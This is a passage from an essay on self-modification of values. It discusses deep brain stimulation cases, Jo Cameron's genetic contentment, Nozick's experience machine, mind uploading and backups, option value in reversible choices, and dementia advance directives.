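| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which made him feel about normal. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall and for good events to feel good.

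In a 2012 article discussing the case, Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins argued that doctors don't have to exceed a therapeutic setting just because a patient wants it, in the same way that patients don't choose the settings of their pacemakers. They objected that nobody had shown that making people happier this way benefits them, while the treatment is risky and costs tens of thousands of dollars. They didn't think it was necessarily wrong in itself.

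The comparison with pacemakers is poor, because a patient knows much more about his mood than about how to regulate his heartbeat. Cost is a good reason not to implant electrodes in healthy people, but this man already had his, and a higher setting would mainly have drained the battery faster. The lack of evidence is a better reason not to raise the setting, since he had spent only a short time at 4 volts and one more volt had brought his anxiety back.

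His request is still better evidence than most of the approval the clinic could collect. He made it at 3 volts, in an ordinary mood, after trying the alternative. Like the Dutch patient who chose stimulation while his device was off, he was outside the state he wanted when he asked for it. He could also find fault with a pleasant state, since he had called 5 volts too much. He eventually accepted the refusal but later stopped coming for checkups, and nobody in Tübingen knows what became of him.

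The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that her job is to bring patients "from minus 10 to 0". She predicts that stimulating people's reward systems will lead them to demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, who stimulates a different part of that system, says too much current has only made his patients feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

Some of his earlier patients had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens and usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One said he had noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral. He visited it the day after the operation. A woman mentioned that she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years. These wishes are harmless, and a depressed person is probably better off for having them, but neither patient seems to have traced the wish to the electrode.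 Someone who doesn't know that a treatment gave her a wish has no reason to ask whether she should keep it.

### Jo Cameron

All of these patients were ill, which makes it hard to separate the effects of happiness from those of illness and relief. Jo Cameron, a retired teacher, has been cheerful all her life. Doctors noticed her at 66 because she needed no strong painkillers after a hand operation that is usually very painful.

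Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, traced this to two genetic variants that together seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than other people's. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. Berridge's group has found that anandamide increases "liking" in rats when it reaches certain small areas of the brain. That might help explain her good mood, although nobody has measured the anandamide in her brain.

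Cameron seems to run her life without trouble, which suggests that contentment doesn't always dull people's response to reasons. SBS's *At 71, Jo has never felt pain or anxiety* reports that she taught in a primary school, then retrained to work with people with severe mental disabilities, whose aggressive behaviour she said never riled her. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the Far Out Initiative says that she cries at sad films. When something bad happens, she looks for a remedy and doesn't dwell on it, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*.

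She can also criticize her own condition. ABC reports that she said it would be nice to have a warning "when something's wrong". She didn't notice that her hip was failing until it had badly degenerated, and she has often smelled her skin burning before realizing that she was hurt. She responded sensibly to these problems once she knew about them, but she often learned of them from other people or by smell, when anyone else would have felt pain.

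Cameron is good evidence that premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. But she is one person, and much of what researchers know about her moods comes from her own answers. She also grew up with this temperament and formed her values with it, so her case can't show whether a woman who became like her at 45 would keep the values she had at 44. Doctors can't yet copy her condition with a pill. Drugs that block the same enzyme had failed in clinical trials when Habib and colleagues described her.

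### The experience machine

Many people would hesitate even if a treatment promised real pleasure and no side effects. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in its tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

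Some philosophers suspect that people refuse because they are used to the life they have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay, compared with 50 per cent of those told that they were really rich artists in Monaco and 87 per cent of those told that they were really in prison.

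The answers suggest that people refuse the machine both because they value reality and because they prefer what they already have. If only the first motive mattered, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave, and if only the second did, nearly everyone should have stayed. The prison figure adds little, since someone can value reality highly and still not want to live in a prison cell.

Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84 per cent of students refused Nozick's original offer. He then asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it, and 55 per cent thought the stranger should choose the machine. This version removes the participants' attachment to their own lives and gives the stranger no single familiar life to prefer. The share favouring reality fell from 84 to 45 per cent, if the two sets of answers are comparable. But people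 may apply different standards to strangers, for whom they often care most about comfort. Many participants also gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as fear that the machine would break down.

Familiarity probably explains much of the refusal, though not all of it. A preference for what is familiar, like the students' attachment to their mugs, also isn't always a bias. Someone who learned that she had been in a machine might stay because she loved the people in it, even though they weren't real.

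Nozick's machine would also leave her freer than the clinic's treatment in one respect. He supposed that people would leave the tank every two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose their next experiences. The composer would come out with her old ambition and discover that nobody had really been playing her music. She could decide not to get back in. After the clinic's treatment, she would know that nobody was playing her music but wouldn't mind.

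### If the later life really is good

A hedonist, who thinks a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, would say this worry about reversal is misplaced. A woman who has been happily married for thirty years has no wish to divorce, and nobody considers that a defect in her marriage. If the composer's later life is good, wishing to leave it would only make her a little unhappy and might lead her to give it up for a worse one.

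The hedonist can also answer the problem of the changing standard. On the hedonist's view, pleasure is good for the composer whatever she values, so the treatment changes her preferences without changing what makes her life go well. Her present rating of 3 for the treated life is a mistake if that life would contain more pleasure. The hedonist would also ignore her later approval of the treatment and count only how she felt from day to day.

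The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people want contact with reality because it usually makes them happier. The desire becomes so firm that it persists when they imagine the experience machine, where following it would make them less happy. If he is right, people's refusal to enter the machine doesn't show that anything besides happiness is good for them.

The comparison with marriage is fair, and it limits what the three premises can prove, because having no wish to leave is not a defect in a good life. But the hedonist assumes that the composer's later life is good, which is what she is trying to find out. The happily married woman would probably notice if her husband became cruel. If uniform bliss would keep a patient smiling through cruelty, her smile is no evidence of a good marriage. A strict hedonist might answer that cruelty she didn't mind would do her no harm,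 but he would still have to care about her children, who would mind it.

Hedonists also have reasons to distrust a patient who never wants to go back. If Berridge is right, the treatment may make her want to continue even though she hardly enjoys it. Even if she does enjoy it, she may overlook an illness that will shorten her life or make it miserable once the treatment wears off. A hedonist should therefore prefer Pearce's design to uniform bliss, unless the bliss is secure and someone else is watching for problems.

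Silverstein's explanation is less decisive than it looks, because a similar one accounts for the appeal of pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach call pleasure "evolution's boldest trick", since it got animals to pursue what they needed to survive. If the origin of a desire for reality casts doubt on it, the origin of a desire for pleasure should too. The hedonist can reply that anyone experiencing pleasure can feel that it is good, whatever its origin. That is plausible, but it shows only that pleasure is good. The composer never denied this, but she thinks lasting music matters too.

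### Contentment and ambition, bought separately

The composer could ask the clinic's patients whether they still have bad days and whether they can name anything wrong with the treatment. If they were like Cameron, who can explain exactly what she would change about her condition, premise 3 would look doubtful. If they could talk only about the next session, the composer should stay away from the clinic.

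Even patients who reasoned as well as Cameron might not be able to reassure the composer. Cameron wanted to walk, so learning that her hip had failed gave her a reason to have it replaced. After the treatment, the composer would understand a reminder that the third act was unfinished, but she would no longer have the desire that made this a reason to work. The treatment could remove the desire that would make her go back without dulling her response to reasons in general.

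She could also ask the clinic for contentment without the loss of ambition. If she would rate a contented life that includes the opera at 9 even by her present values, the conflict between her two selves would disappear. She would still need to know whether contentment would weaken her ambition, because envy and bad nights may be part of why she goes to the piano.

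## Uploading: survival, copies and backups

If the composer's mind were a computer program, she could copy herself, make the copy content, and see whether it still went to the piano. Uploading, which means running a detailed model of her brain on a computer, would make this experiment possible, but she might not survive being uploaded.

### How far the technology has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on the composer's diary would be a simulation. If someone asked it about a childhood holiday she had never written about, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the holiday or report that it couldn't.

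Emulating a brain requires a map of its neurons and the synapses that connect them. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest complete map, which covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly. It took 44 person-years of labour, even with AI doing part of the work. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. They estimate that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are probably harder to trace.

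Computing power is less of an obstacle. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a supercomputer running a model with as many neurons as a human brain and 100 trillion synapses, but nobody has the data to make such a model match a particular person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away".

Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (March 2026) announced that the start-up Eon Systems had uploaded an insect. Its video shows a virtual fly walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. The brain model, based on a real fly's wiring, only selected among a few actions. The legs were moved by a separate body model that researchers had already trained to walk. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty and eat when it touched sugar would produce much the same video. Eon Systems'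 *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a model without an individual's memories or synaptic strengths is generic and isn't an upload, and by that standard nobody has uploaded any animal.

### What the upload would report

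Suppose the technology worked perfectly and the composer's upload woke up and announced that she had survived. An accurate emulation reproduces whatever would make her say so, including her memories and her belief that she is the composer, so it would say the same thing if she had died during the scan. The announcement is therefore no evidence that she survived, just as a patient's gladness is no evidence of a good outcome if the clinic's patients are all glad whatever happens.

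The clinic's patients judge the treatment by values it gave them, and approve of it, so the composer could at least ask them how they had changed. Even if the upload had all her old values and was honest, it couldn't check whether it was the same person as her.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the original person. To answer the first, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour would never change. Her consciousness could vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, which seems unlikely. It could fade while she went on insisting that nothing had changed, but then she would be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers thinks it is much more plausible that she would stay fully conscious throughout.

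This argument is good but not conclusive. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can accept that it would fade, since the chips would make the person insist that all was well whether or not it did. Chalmers predicts that people will stop worrying once their friends have partly uploaded and seem normal. He may be right that they will, but their friends would seem normal even if the worry were justified.

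### Dave and his successors

Chalmers discusses three ways of uploading someone he calls Dave. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze Dave's brain, slice it up, record its structure and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices copy each neuron's behavior and then replace it. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the brain and leaves it intact.

The case of non-destructive uploading supports pessimism about survival. After the scan there are two people, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's body, and it seems natural for him to keep Dave's house and friends too. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

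Gradual uploading supports optimism about survival. If technicians replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, he presumably survives the first month, and no later month seems more dangerous than the first. After 100 months he is entirely digital and apparently still Dave. Technicians could shorten the process to hours, then seconds, and finally replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

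The two arguments can't both be right about destructive uploading. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate to undergo it, and he considers gradual uploading the safest method. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds her from new matter. Of those who answered, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she survives, and 31 per cent the view that she dies.

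### Survival by degrees

Parfit thought people worry too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discussed someone whose brain is divided and each half put into a new body. The two people who result are different people, so they can't both be the original. But it would be odd to call this as bad as death, when either half alone would have counted as survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, the links of memory, intention, belief and desire between a person at different times. DigiDave has those links to Dave whether or not BioDave is alive.

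These links come in degrees, and values are among them. Parfit called two selves strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links as people normally keep from one day to the next. Suppose an uploaded composer edits herself repeatedly, and each edit preserves 90 per cent of the links to her original self that remain:

Links left after 6 edits = 0.9⁶ = 0.53

Links left after 7 edits = 0.9⁷ = 0.48

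Links left after 20 edits = 0.9²⁰ = 0.12

Each version of the person is strongly connected to the one before, so continuity never breaks, but the last version has little in common with the first. Gandhi's small pills worked the same way. Ordinary ageing can also change someone this much over fifty years, but a person running as software could change as much in an afternoon.

Values may even matter more than memories. In a 2015 survey of relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that changes in a patient's moral character did far more than memory loss to make relatives feel that she was no longer the same person. The relatives may have meant only that her personality was unrecognizable, which is compatible with her having survived.

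If Parfit is right, a destructive upload that kept the composer's values could preserve more of what matters than the clinic's treatment, even though the treatment would keep her brain in her body. Someone who thinks survival requires the living brain would rank the treatment higher. Parfit also thought it could be rational to care less about a later self with whom one has few links. He didn't think this made it acceptable to harm that later self, because he held that great imprudence is morally wrong, much like harming another person.

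### Agar's wager

Agar argues that a sensible person would refuse to upload even if she thought it would probably work. He calls his argument Searle's wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to make a computer think. According to the abstract quoted in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, uploading is irrational because the risk of failure can never be eliminated. *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) identifies the crucial premise as a claim about expected payoffs. A person who uploads loses everything if Searle is right, and Agar thinks she gains too little if Searle is wrong to justify that risk.

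The composer rates her present life at 8. Suppose death scores 0, p is the probability that uploading kills her, and U is her rating of life as an upload. Uploading is then the better bet if:

(1 − p) × U > 8

If U is 9, p must be below about 11 per cent. If U is 100, p can be as high as 92 per cent. She therefore can't decide from the risk alone. She also needs to know how good the uploaded life would be by her present standards, which is what Agar doubts in the case of radical enhancement. If she were dying and rated her remaining life at 0.5, even a poor chance might be worth taking.

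In *Searle's wager*, Levy replies that a rule against doing anything that might cause death would forbid too much to be useful. He also thinks Agar overestimates the chance that uploading is fatal. The first reply defeats the claim that any risk is too much, but it doesn't answer the comparison of payoffs. It also helps Agar that the risk of uploading, unlike the risk of most activities, can't be measured from outcomes. A driver can look up how many people die on the roads, but the composer couldn't learn p even from a million uploads who seemed happy. She would have to estimate it from arguments like Chalmers's.

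### Trial copies

Andregg says a successful upload would keep a person's values and would be "editable". Someone could therefore change those values later. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulated people. He assumes that nobody understands their brains well enough to redesign them, but that people find useful small adjustments by trial and error.

An uploaded composer could test an adjustment on a copy of herself, which would remove much of the guesswork in choosing a transformative experience. The clinic's former patients may differ from her in ways that matter, but a copy would start with all her traits and habits. She could run a second, untreated copy for comparison. If the treated copy was content and still finished the third act, she would know that she can be both content and ambitious.

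If the copy abandoned the opera and rated its new life at 9, she would still have to choose between its rating and her own rating of 3. If she tried a hundred edits and adopted the one whose copy argued for it best, she might simply be choosing the edit that produced the most persuasive copy.

The copies would also have interests of their own. Hanson expects emulated workers to make copies that do a few hours' work and then end. He compares this to going to a party and not remembering it the next day. That comparison is reasonable for a copy that lasts an afternoon, but one that had been happy for a year would lose much more. Anders Sandberg, in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), recommends treating an emulation as if it had the same mental properties as the original brain. Under that rule, the composer couldn't delete the contented copy just because the trial was over. The copy would remember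 agreeing to the trial but might no longer agree to be deleted.

### Why a backup is not an undo button

The composer could instead save a copy of herself, edit the running version and load the saved copy if things went badly. But somebody has to want to load it, and if the edit made her as content as the clinic's patients, she never would. Chalmers doubts that future people will want to reconstruct everyone who left records. The composer could ask a friend to restore her after ten years, but by then the friend would be overruling a competent adult who said she was happy, much as the deprogrammers did.

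Loading the backup would also replace the later self with an earlier person, rather than give the later self her old values. If she had married and raised a child in those ten years, the restored composer would remember neither. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* explains that a digital twin of someone's brain needs constant updating, because learning, ageing and illness keep changing the original. A backup is useful because nobody updates it, but that also means it has less in common with the running composer every year.

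She might prefer to restore only her ambition and keep her memories. That would require finding the ambition among trillions of synapses. It would also be another edit to her values, and she would judge it by the values she had by then. A person with a biological brain couldn't load a backup with present methods. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (2026) notes that current recording tools can't read a brain's synapses without destroying the brain, and can't write an identity into one.

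The friend could run the backup alongside the later self instead of ending her. There would then be two composers, one who wants to finish the opera and one who wants to sell the piano. BioDave could claim Dave's house because he had the original body, but neither composer has the original body. The later one has lived the last ten years, and the earlier one has the values that led her to make the backup. Giving each copy a vote would only reward whichever of them copied herself more often. An agreement made before the backup would work better, and both would remember accepting it. The composer would have good reason to make it fair, since she couldn't count on being only one of them.

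### Whoever controls the hardware

Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or secretly copy an emulated person. Hanson expects emulated people to fear the theft of copies for similar reasons, and a comment on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* raises the possibility of a sadist making millions of copies to torture. If Beth had been emulated, the dean who wanted more work out of her could have changed a file overnight instead of using brainwashers.

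He could even have obtained her consent. Suppose he has 300 different ways of asking an uploaded Beth to accept an edit, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. He tries each on a fresh copy and deletes the copies that refuse. The chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

He then has that conversation with the real Beth, who will probably agree too. She will remember one polite request that she freely accepted.

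Carl Shulman suggested in 2010 that an organization could keep its emulated workers loyal by regularly replacing them with a saved version it trusted. If Beth began to doubt that philosophy was worth her evenings, the dean could likewise replace her with a backup made before the doubt began.

The composer could avoid such people by owning the computer herself. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded person who could modify her own thinking might become cut off from the rest of humanity. She could make a whole series of changes in one morning, like Gandhi taking all his pills, with nobody there to object. She might therefore give a friend a password needed to approve any edit. If she ran at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson thinks would be typical, and her friend took a weekend to decide, the wait would feel to her like about five and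 a half years.

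## Which changes leave a person able to reconsider

A password can prevent an edit, but undoing one that has gone wrong requires someone to notice the problem, want to reverse the edit and be able to. The composer's clinic could stock an antidote for every patient and still rarely use it, because few patients would ask for it.

### Six things a person needs

A person is able to reconsider a change if she has the means, the understanding and the motive to re-examine it, and to undo it if it proves bad. In practice she needs six things:

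- a technical way back, such as an antidote or an off switch
- memory and understanding of her former outlook
- intact reasoning
- a possible motive, meaning that some bad results would make her want to go back
- freedom from other people's control
- enough time to notice a problem and act on it

Someone who lacks one of these may be stuck even if she has the other five. A psychedelic overturned Elijah's worldview, and he had a motive to go back but no way to do it. The clinic's patients may be able to go back but lack a motive. The table gives rough judgments of eight modifications in their usual forms.

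| Modification | Way back | Memory of old outlook | Reasoning | Possible motive | Freedom from control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short drug course | It wears off | Good | Mostly intact | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| One psychedelic session | None for what she learned | Good, with some distortion | Usually intact afterwards | Yes | Depends on the setting | Only afterwards |
| Brain stimulation | Off switch for many effects | Good | Usually intact, but not in mania | Usually | Partial, since doctors control the settings | Yes |
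| Lobotomy | None | Varies | Often damaged | Often weak | Little in hospital | Too late to help |
| Indoctrination | Leaving the group | Good, but retold as error | Intact, but short of outside facts | Weak while inside | Little | Little |
| Cognitive enhancement | Depends on the method | Good | Improved | Yes, if values stay the same | Usually | Yes |
| Uniform bliss | Depends on the method | Good | Possibly dulled | Hardly any | Depends on who supplies it | Yes |
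| Direct value editing | Another edit | Good | Intact | None, if the edit removed it | Depends on who makes the edit | Yes |

A method's physical invasiveness is a poor predictor of how well a person can reconsider afterwards. Implanting electrodes requires drilling through the skull, but the patient can usually have the stimulator turned off. A recruit who was only talked into joining a group may not get an hour alone to think while he lives with it, though his position improves as soon as he moves out.

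Value editing looks almost as safe as a short drug course except for the missing motive, so it is easy to underestimate.

Reversing a change also rarely undoes all of its effects, so it matters which effects a person can't reverse. Pugh points out that minor surgery and an amputation both leave permanent marks, but nobody thinks a small scar matters as much as a lost leg. If the composer took the antidote after ten years, she would recover her ambition at fifty-five but have ten fewer years in which to use it.

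### What a way back is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why people should be especially cautious about steps they can't undo. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it shouldn't build just because the expected benefits are slightly greater than the expected costs, even if it doesn't mind taking risks. By building now, it would lose the chance to use what it learns. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that can still be revised when more is known.

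The composer can do the same kind of calculation. Suppose that, by her present values, a treatment has a 0.6 chance of a good result worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of a bad result worth −20. Refusing is worth 0. If she can never go back:

Expected value = (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = 6 − 8 = −2

She should refuse. Now suppose she would always reverse a bad result, at a total cost of 3 for the lost time and the second procedure:

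Expected value = (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −3) = 6 − 1.2 = 4.8

The way back is worth 6.8 to her, and it turns a bad bet into a good one. But this assumes that her later self will use it. If her later self would reverse only a share q of the bad results, then:

Expected value = −2 + 6.8q

The treatment is worth trying only if q exceeds 2 ÷ 6.8, or about 0.29. If q is zero, the antidote adds nothing, however well it works. And q may well be low, because "bad" means bad by the composer's present values, and a later self who has lost those values may be delighted with the result.

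She can't work out q from the clinic's records, because they don't show how many treatments went badly. Suppose four patients in every hundred ask to go back. If the treatment went badly for only five, most of those five are asking to go back. If it went badly for forty, q is at most 0.1 and the expected value is −1.32.

Refusing also keeps an option open, since the composer could still have the treatment next year. If she could learn for certain by waiting whether it would suit her, she would accept it only in the good case. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus the harm of another year of bad nights, and could be better than a trial with guaranteed reversal. But she may be unable to learn some of what she needs to know without having the treatment, which is the difficulty Paul raises.

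Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes the same kind of forecast in a more familiar setting. At one o'clock he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, which he now thinks is worse than not logging on. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts this and stays off. He can do better by installing an app that logs him off after five minutes, provided it doesn't cost too much. His old preference returns when he logs off, so if he stays for half an hour he will at least regret it, whereas the composer might feel no regret.

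### Trials that end by themselves

A trial period is the most obvious safeguard, but its value depends largely on what happens if the patient does nothing. If a month's trial becomes permanent unless she objects, the clinic is relying entirely on q. If the treatment wears off after a month, she will get her old values back whether or not she wants them, and can then decide with some experience of both lives. The Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease was in a similar position when he chose, because his doctors had switched off his stimulator before asking him.

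Automatic expiry has a price, because it also interrupts treatments that are going well. Suppose the interruption costs 1 when the result is good, and that the composer then judges correctly and resumes the treatment:

Expected value = (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × −3) = 4.2

That is better than relying on her later self unless q is above about 0.91.

When the change expires, she regains her values, but she may have sold the piano or turned down a commission while she didn't care about either. She may also remember the month too fondly to judge it fairly, or "want" another dose without having much enjoyed the last one. And an effect may outlast its cause, as the benefits of brain stimulation did in some long-treated patients. Pugh cites an earlier study that found no lasting effect after six months of treatment. The effects of a short trial are therefore more likely to end when they are supposed to,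 though the trial may be too short to reveal a slow loss.

Dividing the treatment into stages helps only if someone compares each stage with the starting point, because each of Gandhi's pills looked acceptable to the man who had taken the one before. The order also matters. The clinic could treat the composer's insomnia first and her envy second, and leave her wish for lasting music alone until she had seen the results, because she needs that wish to judge the other changes.

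### The nobleman's wife

The composer could also give the decision to a trustee who hasn't had the treatment. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

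In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit compares this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. But the nobleman is of sound mind, and most people think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. Parfit answers that the wife may feel she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the cynic is only his later self, in which case the only person who could release her no longer exists.

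Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the older man is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away his land. Parfit himself says that people can't make promises on behalf of their later selves. Beck adds that the wife has changed over the years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. If her husband's change was like a death, she may no longer be his wife, since her marriage vows would have ended with him. Beck doesn't think Parfit has to accept all this, because both spouses keep many of their old memories and traits, but then the husband also keeps some right to release her from her promise.

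Beck's dilemma is a serious problem for any trustee. The later self can cancel the arrangement if it is the same person as the earlier self, and if it is a different person, the earlier self had no authority to make the arrangement.

The nobleman also didn't need help to reconsider. He remembered his socialism, could argue about it, and had had years to hear the other side. His document protected a particular answer by taking away his ability to change it. The composer has a better reason to appoint a trustee if the treatment might leave her unable to take her old values seriously. The trustee's job would then be to make sure she re-examines the treatment, whether or not she ends up choosing the opera.

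Trustees make mistakes, of course. Suppose a friend would reverse 80 per cent of the bad results but also 20 per cent of the good ones, again at a cost of 3:

Good results = 0.6 × [(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −3)] = 4.44

Bad results = 0.4 × [(0.8 × −3) + (0.2 × −20)] = −2.56

Expected value = 4.44 − 2.56 = 1.88

Having even this rather clumsy friend makes the treatment worth trying. The calculation leaves out what it would be like for the composer if a friend reversed a change she was happy with.

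### Margo, who was happy

Many people already write advance directives to guide the medical care of a later self who may see things differently. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following such directives even when the later patient seems to want something else.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why anyone should respect people's choices about their own lives. He prefers the answer that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. The fact that people usually know their own interests best can't be the whole explanation, because people are also free to do things they know are bad for them, such as smoking. Someone with severe dementia can no longer shape his life according to his values, but he could before, and that included shaping how his life would end. Dworkin calls this "precedent autonomy".

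Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. Dworkin argues that if the man begs while of sound mind, doctors should give him the blood, even if he will be appalled tomorrow, because he is making a new autonomous choice. They should follow the document if he begs because an accident has deranged him. Dworkin accepts that this reasoning has a harsh result in dementia. If a patient signed a refusal of life-prolonging care while competent and now pleads to live, respect for his autonomy requires doctors to deny his plea, though they may have other reasons to grant it.

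The best-known test of this view is the case of Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease whom Dworkin discussed in a 1993 book. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) describes how she played the same songs again and again, couldn't remember her carers' names, and enjoyed reading and painting. A medical student called her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that, years earlier, she had asked not to have her life prolonged if she developed dementia, and he thought doctors should do as she had asked. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues instead that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life.

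Dworkin's defenders say that Margo never changed her mind. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh's comparison with Saul, who revoked his old values when he became a Christian. The values of a patient with dementia merely disappear "beyond the horizon". A man who ends up in a wheelchair may find that life is better than he feared, but unlike someone with severe dementia, he can compare his fears with the facts.

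Sergeant answers with the example of Carl, a teacher who nursed his grandmother through dementia and asked not to have his life prolonged if he ever stopped recognizing his family. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of the request, he no longer sees the point of it. Carl didn't choose to forget, but his doctor should obviously respect his new view. Sergeant then imagines that Carl loses the same memories to Alzheimer's and says he has learned to enjoy what is left. If Carl can still value things, Sergeant argues, his carers should work out what he would want now, even if he can't make the decision himself.

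Carl can still reconsider after the crash, since he learns what he used to think, considers it and rejects it. His case proves that people should sometimes respect a change nobody chose, but not that they should respect a change that destroys the ability to reconsider. Dworkin seems right that Margo hasn't changed her mind. It doesn't follow that her old opinion should decide whether she gets antibiotics, because she is the one who would die, and she is enjoying herself. Even if den Hartogh is right about which values are hers, that doesn't resolve Dresser's worry about what people may do to a contented woman in the name of those values.

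After the treatment, the composer would be competent, like the Jehovah's Witness who begs while competent, so by Dworkin's rule she could cancel any directive she had signed. Her friend could hold her to it only if the treatment had damaged her judgment.

### Who decides that the time has come

A directive also has to specify when it applies. Wijsbek and Nys discuss a 74-year-old Dutch woman, whom they call Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs. Cornel asked in writing for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband, and she authorized him and their daughter to make sure doctors took the request seriously. In 2015, after a doctor had told her that the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm such a request, she changed the wording to say that she wanted euthanasia when she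 thought the time was right.

By 2016 Mrs. Cornel was in a nursing home and didn't recognize herself in the mirror. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when her doctor, Marinou Arends, asked her three times whether to help her die, she never said yes. Everyone Arends consulted agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably. Arends sedated her without telling her why and ended her life. Prosecutors charged Arends, a court acquitted her, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2020.

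Mrs. Cornel's case is easier than Margo's because she was suffering, so her old wishes and her present welfare supported the same decision. But her revised wording left the decision about timing to a later self who could no longer make it. The composer would repeat this mistake if she wrote, "Reverse the treatment if I come to think it has failed." She would do better to name things that other people can check, such as whether she has opened the score in the past three months or has stopped answering her sister's letters.

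### Asking in advance to be overruled

Some people with bipolar disorder or psychosis that comes and goes write self-binding directives, in which they consent in advance to compulsory treatment and tell their doctors to ignore them if they later refuse it. People also call these Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, and found that only Dutch law explicitly provides for self-binding directives. Under Dutch law, an independent doctor must check that the patient has decision-making capacity when writing the directive. The patient must describe the circumstances in which treatment should start, what it should be, how long it may last and when it must stop. These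 are good rules for any directive about one's own mind, especially the limit on duration. But getting legal permission to use the directive can take more than four weeks, and a manic patient can spend her savings in a weekend. The new law in England and Wales is weaker. It requires clinicians to consider a patient's "advance choice document" but gives nobody a statutory right to make one, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026).

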